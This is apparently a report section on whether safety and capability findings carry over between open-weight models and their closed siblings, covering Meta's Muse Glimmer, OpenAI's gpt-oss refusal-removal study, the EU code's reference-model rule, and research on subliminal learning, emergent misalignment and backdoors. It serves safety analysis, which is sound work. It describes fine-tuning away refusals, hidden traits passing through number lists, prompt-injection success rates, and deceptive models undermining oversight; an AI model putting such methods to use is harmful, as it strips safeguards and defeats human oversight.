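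Most of the other benchmarks can't be combined like this because of their test conditions. Eight of the benchmarks in Glimmer's main table also appear, under the same or nearly the same name, in Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1, which shows the Muse Spark scores in a chart and describes the conditions in the text. In the table below, "not given" means that the condition is missing from Glimmer's model card, where Meta refers readers to its technical report for further detail.

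| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer's score and conditions | Muse Spark 1.1's conditions | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7; Terminus 2 harness | Harness with only a command-line tool | Different harness |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0; "Text (AA)" version | All 2,500 questions | Different questions |
| GDPval-AA | 953 (Elo); version 2 | No version number | Possibly different versions |
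| MCP Atlas | 75.5; "Public" version | 1,000 tasks, run by Scale AI | Probably different tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2; harness not given | 731 tasks with mini-swe-agent | Unknown harness |
| OSWorld-Verified | 65.9; task set and step limit not given | 361 tasks, up to 200 steps each | Unknown task set and limit |
| DeepSearchQA | 74.6; search engine not given | Search engine chosen by Meta | Unknown search engine |
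| CharXiv Reasoning | 78.8; grader not given | 1,000 questions, graded by gpt-oss-120b | Unknown grader |

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, feeds results back to it and determines when to stop. The same model can finish more tasks with a better harness.

Different effort settings also complicate the comparison in most rows. Meta ran Muse Glimmer at "high" effort and its own runs of Muse Spark 1.1 at "xhigh", although Glimmer also supports "xhigh". Effort can affect scores considerably, as when going from medium to high raised gpt-oss-120b's score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.8 points.

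Google DeepMind and Meta both published results for Gemma 4 31B, which gives a rough idea of how much scores for the same model can differ between documents. The two companies report the same score on AIME 2026 and nearly the same score on SciCode. On MMMU Pro, which tests reasoning about images, Google DeepMind reports 76.9 and Meta reports 73. On Humanity's Last Exam, Google DeepMind reports 19.5 and Meta reports 23.6, again for the "Text (AA)" version. These differences of about four points don't come from the model, so a gap of that size between Glimmer and Muse Spark in a table compiled from separate documents would mean very little.

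Comparisons of safety scores can be even more misleading. Glimmer's card lists an attack success rate of 28.4% on "Siren AgentDojo", and Meta's July report lists 0.7% for Muse Spark 1.1 on "AgentDojo". The Siren attacks may just be harder, so the scores don't establish that the open model is forty times as vulnerable to prompt injection. The card doesn't explain what "Siren" adds, but attacks in Meta's Siren test also succeed 25.6% of the time against Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen.

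Outsiders with an account could run both models themselves. This is the best remedy, but they can easily make mistakes too. The command Meta suggests for serving Muse Glimmer splits 131,072 tokens of context among four parallel requests, so each gets 32,768. If the model is still reasoning when its share runs out, it returns no answer and no error message, and an evaluation script will count that as a wrong answer. Meta recommends four times as much context for evaluations. A tester who missed this advice would find a gap between the open and closed models caused by the server settings.

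### What "on par" requires

OpenAI describes its safety results with phrases such as "on par" and "about parity" without stating a margin. Its safety tables also lack confidence intervals, effort levels and, except for SimpleQA, the number of prompts.

The number of prompts matters because a small test can't distinguish equal models from moderately different ones. Suppose that two models each give safe answers to 95 out of 100 prompts. The standard error of the difference between them is:

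√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +5 points. An ordinary significance test would show "no significant difference" here, but it would often show the same if one model really were 5 points worse. Treating that result as parity would let developers claim parity by running evaluations too small to detect a real difference.

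Equivalence testing assumes that the models differ meaningfully until the data show otherwise. The tester picks a margin, the largest difference that would still count as equal for the purpose at hand. The models pass only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in their scores lies inside the margin, which limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to about 5%. In the example with 100 prompts and a margin of 2 points, the models can't pass even with identical scores.

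The number of prompts needed depends on the margin and on the power, which is the probability that two truly equal models will pass. For two models at 95%, a margin of 2 points and 80% power, the calculation is:

prompts per model = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,030

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of error and the 1.282 from the 80% power, with the remaining 20% chance of failure split between appearing too much better and appearing too much worse. With about 2,000 prompts, the interval extends 1.1 points each way, so the observed scores must be within 0.9 points of each other. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of prompts required.

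A developer needs fewer prompts, about 1,470, to show only that its open model isn't more than 2 points worse, because it has to rule out a difference in just one direction. The full equivalence test is the right one for a transfer claim.

OpenAI's published scores give some indication of how large some of its test sets are. On the standard test for sexual content involving minors, the four models score 100%, 97.1%, 99.0% and 100%. These scores would fit a set of about 100 prompts, with zero, three, one and zero unsafe answers, although larger sets would fit too. If the set is that small, the perfect scores are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a model that gives unsafe answers 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 100 prompts safely.

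SimpleQA is large enough for an equivalence test. With 4,000 questions, the 3.2-point difference in hallucination rates between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini has a 90% interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.8 points. The models pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2, and the difference is statistically significant either way. Whether they are "on par" depends on the margin, so the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Testers who choose it afterward will tend to pick one just wide enough for the models to pass.

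The figure of 2,030 assumes that the models' failures are unrelated. If both models get the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer prompts are enough. For example, if each model fails on 5% of prompts, including 4% on which both fail, their results differ on only 2% of prompts, and about 430 prompts are enough. But 2,000 prompts made by combining ten jailbreak tricks with 200 requests provide much less information than 2,000 unrelated prompts, because a model that answers one version of a request safely will often answer the others safely too.

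A test of the overall average can miss differences like those on BBQ, where the two models' averages are equal but their scores on both halves differ. A developer that claims parity in every category has to test every category. Two identical models with an 80% chance of passing each of eleven independent tests would pass all eleven only 9% of the time, so the developer would need considerably more prompts in each category.

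### Equal scores from different causes

Even a properly tested match in scores doesn't show that two models behave the same way. If each answers 95% of prompts safely, they may fail on the same 5% or on completely different prompts, in which case they disagree on 10% of the test. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the overall scores, but they could from each model's results on every prompt.

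Two models can also succeed on the same prompts for different reasons. One might refuse any prompt that names a dangerous chemical, while the other refuses based on the user's apparent intent. They would score the same on a test in which every harmful request names a dangerous chemical. If an attacker replaced the names with descriptions, the first would comply and the second might still refuse.

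In OpenAI's own results, gpt-oss-20b scores 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, slightly above o3's 98.4%, but trails o3 by almost 12 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. OpenAI believes the gpt-oss models are strong at mathematics because they use very long chains of thought effectively. gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, and at low effort its score with tools falls to 57.5%. OpenAI gives no low-effort score for o3, so readers can't tell whether the closed model depends on long reasoning as much. If it doesn't, limiting both models to short chains of thought would open a large gap on AIME, where they score about the same at high effort.

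## When developers infer the sibling's risk from the flagship's

Developers sometimes apply findings about a closed model to an open one, while outsiders usually want to do the reverse. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it rated the model's potential to contribute to a catastrophe in three areas. It tested Glimmer in one area and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0.

### Three ratings, two of them inferred

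Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the "high risk" threshold if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta says that Muse Glimmer isn't capable enough to count as "Frontier AI" under the framework, but that it assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence".

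| Risk | Muse Spark 1.0 (April 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower |
| Cyber | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) |

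Meta justifies the two inferred ratings by saying that Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0. It couldn't use that reason for chemical and biological risk, because a model can be weaker than a high-risk model and still be high-risk, so Meta compared Glimmer with other open models on the six science and laboratory tests it had also used for Muse Spark. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger than the others. The table shows how many percentage points Glimmer scored above (+) or below (−) each model.

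| Test | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against Qwen3.6-27B | Against Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | −9.1 | −4.4 | −17.4 |
| HPCT | −1.7 | +3.6 | −7.3 |
| VCT | −6.5 | +3.3 | −11.0 |
| WMDP, biology | +0.6 | +1.7 | −2.6 |
| WMDP, chemistry | −5.3 | +0.4 | −9.0 |
| ProtocolQA | +4.4 | +11.1 | −1.7 |

Glimmer leads the three smaller models on two tests and comes last on one. It trails Kimi K3 on all six, though by only 1.7 points on ProtocolQA. Meta concludes that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran a suite of tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. It published Muse Spark 1.0's scores on that suite in April, but Glimmer's card gives only the resulting rating.

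### The argument from weakness

Meta's inference for cyber and loss of control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Muse Spark 1.0's risk is moderate or lower.
2. Muse Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark 1.0.
3. A less capable model poses no more risk than a more capable one.
4. So Muse Glimmer's risk is moderate or lower.

This transfer claim is easier to support than most because it only has to establish an upper limit, so Meta doesn't need to know how much weaker Glimmer is. But risk also depends on factors other than capability, and releasing a model's weights changes several of them.

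Safeguards are the most obvious example. Suppose a closed model could help with 10% of attempted attacks, but filters and account bans block 95% of that help, so attackers get help with only 0.5% of attempts. A weaker open model that could help with only 4% of attempts, but has no safeguards, would help attackers eight times as often. So the inference is safe only if the flagship would have earned its rating without the safeguards that the open model lacks.

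Muse Spark 1.0 probably would have received the same cyber risk rating without its safeguards. Meta attributes the rating mainly to the large gap between the model's hacking ability and what its threat scenarios require. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Muse Spark 1.0 solved 65.4% on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored zero on another test, CyScenarioBench. Meta mentions refusals and misuse monitoring as additional protection.

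However, the April rating was for Muse Spark as deployed in Meta AI, before outside developers could build software around it. For version 1.1, Meta based its assessment on the developer service because that service gave users the most freedom. People who download Glimmer have at least as much freedom, and Meta built the model to work as an agent.

### Is Glimmer weaker at the relevant tasks?

Glimmer scores below Muse Spark 1.0 on all six chemical and biological tests, but its card gives no scores for hacking or for the abilities involved in loss of control. Readers therefore can't check the claim that it is "broadly weaker" in those two areas.

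Scientific knowledge is a poor guide to hacking ability. In the roughly ten weeks between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Muse Spark, its score on the WMDP biology questions rose by 0.6 points and its MBCT score fell slightly. Its Cybench score, meanwhile, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards. A model that knows less biology than another is therefore not necessarily worse at hacking.

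Meta trained Glimmer specifically to use tools reliably, follow long plans and recover from errors, which could also make it better at hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking tasks had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Given its size, Glimmer is probably still worse at hacking than Muse Spark 1.0, but the gap could be smaller than its science scores suggest.

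Meta doesn't name the teacher version. If it used Muse Spark 1.1 or later for the on-policy distillation, Glimmer learned from a model much better at hacking than 1.0, the version Meta compares it with. The comparison would still be legitimate, because the argument works with any acceptable model that is stronger than Glimmer, but a direct test of Glimmer would be more important.

Attackers can also fine-tune Glimmer's weights, which they couldn't do with Muse Spark 1.0. The relevant comparison is between Muse Spark 1.0 as Meta rated it and Glimmer after someone has tried to make it more dangerous. Meta's card doesn't mention any such attempt.

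### Propensities don't follow capability

For loss of control, Meta assessed both capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). It concluded that Muse Spark 1.0 lacked the combination needed for a catastrophe.

A less capable model doesn't necessarily behave better. Muse Spark 1.1, which is more capable than 1.0, misbehaved far less often on the Agentic Misalignment test and scored 95.7 on MASK, an honesty test, compared with 89.1 for 1.0. A weaker relative of 1.0 could therefore plausibly behave worse than 1.0 does.

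Meta could reply that a model with weak capabilities can't cause a catastrophe, whatever its propensities. Meta found that Muse Spark 1.0 couldn't do the sustained, creative technical work that might speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. The model also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without getting worse at its main task. If these limits alone justified the rating, and Glimmer shares them, Glimmer's propensities matter much less.

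But in the same April report, Meta warns that a systematically deceptive model could undermine oversight even without strong autonomous capabilities, so propensities matter in their own right. Meta already had the MASK and Agentic Misalignment tests, so running them on Glimmer would have cost little compared with training it.

### The case for Meta's approach

Meta's conclusion is probably correct, and Meta openly marked both ratings as inferred. It also tested Glimmer directly in the area where the flagship was dangerous without safeguards. Developers can't run every test on every small model, so it is sensible to skip some that a much stronger related model has already passed.

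The comparison with other open models also gives Meta an argument that doesn't depend on Muse Spark. Meta can argue that Glimmer's marginal risk, the extra risk from releasing it, is small because anyone who wants help with dangerous biology can already download Kimi K3. This argument avoids the problem of missing safeguards because people can download both models and remove their refusals.

A similar argument might work for cyber risk, although Meta doesn't make it in the card. Qwen3.6-27B beats Glimmer by nine points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by about one on SWE-bench Verified, so models with similar general coding ability were already available. These benchmarks are more relevant to cyber risk than biology questions are, though they don't test hacking.

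Wallace and colleagues point out a well-known weakness of marginal risk. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on risk. For cyber and loss of control, the only support for the claim that Glimmer stays within such a limit is the inference from Muse Spark 1.0.

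The argument from weakness doesn't apply to Muse Spark Open in the same way, because it is a version of a flagship rather than a smaller relative of one.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI took a more expensive approach with gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the weights, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and then tested the result. It simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI didn't release the modified models.

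The team used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities. It then trained one version to be better at biology and another at hacking. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The hacking version improved only slightly, partly because the original gpt-oss hadn't refused those tasks.

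OpenAI then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology comparison, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. According to Wallace and colleagues, the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by one point on the exception. OpenAI reports that the modified gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided.

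OpenAI makes essentially the same argument as Meta, that because a closed model is acceptable and the open one is weaker, the open one is acceptable too. Unlike Meta, OpenAI tried to remove the open model's weakness and then measured it on relevant tasks. In biology, it compared the open model with a closed one whose performance wasn't limited by refusals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model didn't reach High capability in either area.

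The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to see whether a difference in pre-training data affected their biology performance. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but not in o4-mini's. The team used the same training to remove o4-mini's refusals. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the team concluded that reducing the data had little effect. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Still, developers rarely disclose a difference between an open model and a closed one and then try to measure how much it matters, as OpenAI did here.

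### Unequal conditions and outside reviewers

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology. It compared the modified version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open models from Chinese developers. On the long-form biology questions, only OpenAI's models could browse the web. OpenAI also hadn't fine-tuned the Chinese models to be dangerous.

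These conditions make gpt-oss look stronger relative to its competitors than it was. For OpenAI's purpose, this bias is cautious. If an unmodified competitor without a browser can nearly match the modified gpt-oss, releasing gpt-oss probably doesn't add much. But these results can't be used to measure the gap between the models.

OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and added the other two models when they came out partway through the study. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the modified gpt-oss generally performed better than R1. OpenAI relied on the newer models to argue that gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, so the case for releasing it would have been weaker a few weeks earlier.

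OpenAI has given two descriptions of how close the modified gpt-oss came to o3 in SecureBio's comparison. In the model card, OpenAI says that it remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Wallace and colleagues say that it performed similarly to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing. Their description covers four automated tests, while the one in the model card also covers design tasks and manual attempts to elicit dangerous answers, which may explain the difference.

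SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the study's methods. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details and an hour to question the team. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled high urgency. As a result, OpenAI added training data on laboratory protocols and created a new test from protocols that weren't available online.

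OpenAI also explains why it rejected the other three high-urgency recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted it to let the model make several attempts and pick the best one in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.
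- They proposed measuring how well an open model could fill in for a closed one whenever the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless substitute tasks, so the result wouldn't say much about real attacks.

The last of these would have been especially relevant to open siblings, since an attacker can use both models and turn to the open one only when the closed one refuses. The card doesn't describe the other eight recommendations that OpenAI didn't adopt.

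"Worst case" also slightly overstates what the study tested. The team acknowledges that it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Methods for improving models also keep getting better, while the weights stay available. The results show what a capable team could do with gpt-oss in 2025, and they are still far more informative than tests of the model as released.

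### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, sets conditions for this kind of inference. Its safety chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk and then skip independent external testing for that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a model with this status can also be exempt from the requirement to publish summaries of its safety documents.

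The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment, its risks are acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) and safety mitigations. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters.
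- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer doesn't foresee any "materially different" way in which it could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
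- There are "no known differences" in the characteristics listed above that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

If the developer is uncertain about the reference model or the measurements, it has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

Muse Glimmer is a good worked example, although the code probably wouldn't apply to it. The safety chapter is for the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the chapter chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold, not counting the teacher's computation. The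 table is an illustration, not a legal finding. It uses Muse Spark 1.0 as the reference model and assumes that Meta has completed the code's assessment and sent the AI Office a report.

| Condition | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's risk is acceptable | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, on Meta's rating | Yes, on Meta's rating |
| Developer has visibility into it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
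| No materially different route to harm | Doubtful, because attackers can retrain the model privately | Doubtful, for the same reason | Unclear |
| All relevant scores equal or lower | Yes, on the six published tests | No scores in the card | No scores in the card |
| No known difference that materially raises risk | Probably not met, because the safeguards are missing | Arguable, because safeguards weren't the main reason for the rating | Unclear without propensity results |

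Meta's benchmark evidence is strongest in chemistry and biology, but the missing safeguards also matter most there. Meta needed those safeguards to bring Muse Spark's risk down from high, so lower scores alone wouldn't make Glimmer "similarly safe". In cyber, the missing safeguards may not matter much, but "broadly weaker" can't replace the scores that the code calls for. Running the April report's cyber tests on Glimmer would provide those scores.

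The code also treats a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as potential sources of risk, so a developer would struggle to argue that publishing the weights has no bearing on risk. For the full assessment, the code requires testers to match the skills of likely attackers, including through fine-tuning. Testing an open model to that standard would be similar to OpenAI's study.

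gpt-oss would come closer to meeting the conditions with o3 as the reference, since o3 was already on the EU market when the code came out. OpenAI had relevant scores from a version trained to be dangerous, and the only biology test on which its researchers put that version ahead of o3 was by one point, which the code might let it disregard. OpenAI would still have to show that publishing the weights doesn't create a materially different route to harm.

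A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks aren't acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. If the results were bad, the developer could add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw the service, but people would still have the weights of an open model.

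## Which differences have changed results in experiments

Nobody can list every difference between an open model and its closed relative, so a disclosure standard should prioritize the differences that have changed results in experiments. The most useful experiments apply the same procedure to several models and compare the results. Two fine-tuning experiments from 2025 are especially relevant because their results varied a lot between models.

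### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the word "owl" never appeared in the training data.

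The student can pick up a way of speaking as well as a preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with a cat-loving teacher, in which the student's answers included "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues then paired teachers with students built on other models. The trait passed reliably when both had the same base model and generally didn't otherwise. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, as each could pass a trait to the other. According to the paper, these two models started from the same initial weights, which customers couldn't have guessed from the names.

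A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its preference for owls is 2a.

| Model | a | b | Number answer (a + b) | Fondness for owls (2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Teacher, after learning to love owls | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Student from the same start, trained on the teacher's number answer | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
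| Unrelated model | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated model, trained on the teacher's number answer | 0.45 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Training teaches both models to give the teacher's number, and it changes a and b equally because they contribute equally to that answer. The related student's answer starts too low, so training raises a and strengthens the student's preference for owls. The unrelated model's answer starts too high, so training lowers it and weakens that model's preference for owls.

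Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single small training step. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on any input can't move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. This isn't guaranteed if their starting weights differ. In an experiment with small image classifiers, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's outputs on random noise. The outputs it imitated had nothing to do with digits, and it learned only if the two networks had the same initial weights.

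The explanation for language models is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute than training all of a model's weights. The strongest results came from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concentrates on open models because, it notes, OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service fine-tunes models. Other researchers have found the effect in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. The digit classifiers didn't use LoRA, so the basic mechanism doesn't depend on it, but the effect could still be weak or absent when a developer trains all of a large language model's weights.

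This makes the starting weights of distilled siblings worth disclosing. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, whereas Muse Spark 1.2 is a much larger mixture of experts. If Glimmer's teacher had the same design as Spark 1.2, the two can't have started from the same weights, so Glimmer probably didn't acquire hidden traits from unrelated text. It could still have learned any trait visible in the teacher's token probabilities.

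A shared base model would make that route more likely. If a developer used its flagship to write safety examples for an open model with the same base, the open model might pick up some of the flagship's other habits even if the developer checked every example for unwanted content. Google DeepMind removed examples in which a model misidentified itself from Gemma 4's post-training data, but removing such visible traces wouldn't stop a trait from passing through number lists. To judge the risk, readers would need to know which model wrote the examples and whether it shared initial weights with Gemma.

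### The same bad habit in different models

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns a narrow bad habit and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They asked the models open-ended questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

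Open models gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o after training on the insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of only 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Researchers who tested only the Qwen model would have underestimated GPT-4o's rate by a factor of about three.

Turner and colleagues changed the training data to bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Open models trained on this data gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and stayed coherent in 99% of cases, which is evidence against the view that open models are more resistant. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters.

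The size of the effect therefore depends on the combination of model and data. Even if a developer disclosed that its open and closed models respond almost identically to the insecure code, the two models might respond very differently to the medical advice.

Nobody has fully explained the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen. The two differ in size, pre-training data and post-training, and Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, so insecure code may be less of a departure for it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the open models with LoRA on their own machines but had to use OpenAI's service for GPT-4o, so part of the gap may come from the service rather than the model.

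*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes in the training process, the data and the model before narrow fine-tuning. The researchers varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong examples. The model's state before narrow fine-tuning was more informative. They recorded activations at that stage while the models read the evaluation questions, and used them to predict detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning. This worked for both the pre-trained model and the ordinary assistant version.

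Some of what determines which questions a model will answer badly seems to be present from pre-training onwards. If that holds more widely, a shared base model is a good reason to expect two models to react similarly to narrow fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that they will give bad answers at similar rates overall, because predicting which questions a model will answer badly is different from predicting how its rate will compare with another model's.

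Outsiders can't record these activations in a closed flagship, but a developer could record them in both models and publish the comparison without fine-tuning the flagship on anything harmful.

### Do directions and features carry over?

Findings about a model's internals carry over best between versions of the same base model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made several misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They subtracted one version's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned answers, which gave them a direction associated with misalignment. Removing this direction from the activations of other misaligned versions also made them behave much better, even those trained on different data.

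Zhang and colleagues found a compatible result when they measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on its training prompts and on the unrelated evaluation questions. The two sets of shifts overlapped moderately to strongly, which suggests that fine-tuning moved the activations in much the same directions on both.

Ordinary post-training can change a model more than a narrow fine-tune does. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. An SAE breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The SAEs worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but not for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Sharing a base is therefore a good sign that SAEs will transfer, but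 not a guarantee, and a developer that says only "same base model" hasn't told readers how much post-training changed the model.

Between models of different sizes, a direction first needs translating. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), does this by learning a map from one model's activations to another's. In the simplest version, researchers run the same texts through both models and look for the matrix W that minimises

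sum over texts of |W × (activations in model A) − (activations in model B)|²

Researchers can multiply a direction from model A by a learned matrix, W, and test whether the result has the same effect in model B. To map gpt-oss-120b's vectors of 2,880 numbers to Muse Glimmer's vectors of 6,656, W would need about 19 million entries. Oozeer and colleagues tested learned maps on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used the maps to transfer interventions that removed backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase) and interventions that made models refuse harmful requests.

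This gives some support to the claim that a concept has a counterpart in another model, but outsiders can't use the method on a closed flagship because fitting the map and checking the result both require activations from both models. A developer could do both internally and report only how well a translated direction worked.

It is easier to show that two models contain something with the same function. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that GPT-4o has a "toxic persona" feature, and that strengthening or weakening it changes how misaligned the model is. This result and the direction Soligo and colleagues found in Qwen suggest that a single direction can strongly influence emergent misalignment in both a closed model and an unrelated open one. They don't show that the two directions represent the same thing, or that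 anyone could have found GPT-4o's by studying Qwen.

Adversarial prompts that work on one model often work on others, but not reliably enough to estimate their success rate on an untested model.

### Tests on the pairs themselves

The experiments above mostly compare unrelated models, or versions of one small model. Tests that compare an open model with a closed one from the same developer are more relevant. OpenAI's safety tables compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, and Wallace and colleagues also trained both models to stop refusing and then compared their knowledge of biology. Meta gave the same six science tests to Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark. Google DeepMind hasn't published paired results for Gemma 4 and Gemini.

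These tests measure only the models' answers, so they don't show whether a direction found in the open model works in the closed one, or whether both would develop emergent misalignment at the same rate. Muse Spark Open makes some of these questions much easier to investigate.

### What the release of Muse Spark 1.2 makes possible

In August 2026, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported that Alexandr Wang had promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Only the closed version existed then, and DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* said that readers couldn't host it themselves. Meta released the promised version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, confirms that Meta started from version 1.2.

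Because of the added safety post-training, the exact weights behind Meta's closed service remain private. PyTorch says in its announcement that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the newer, closed Muse Spark 1.3. Few developers disclose anything this specific about a current closed model. Researchers therefore have good reason to test findings about the open model's knowledge and internal features on 1.3 as well, though the disclosure doesn't reveal how the two models' post-training differs.

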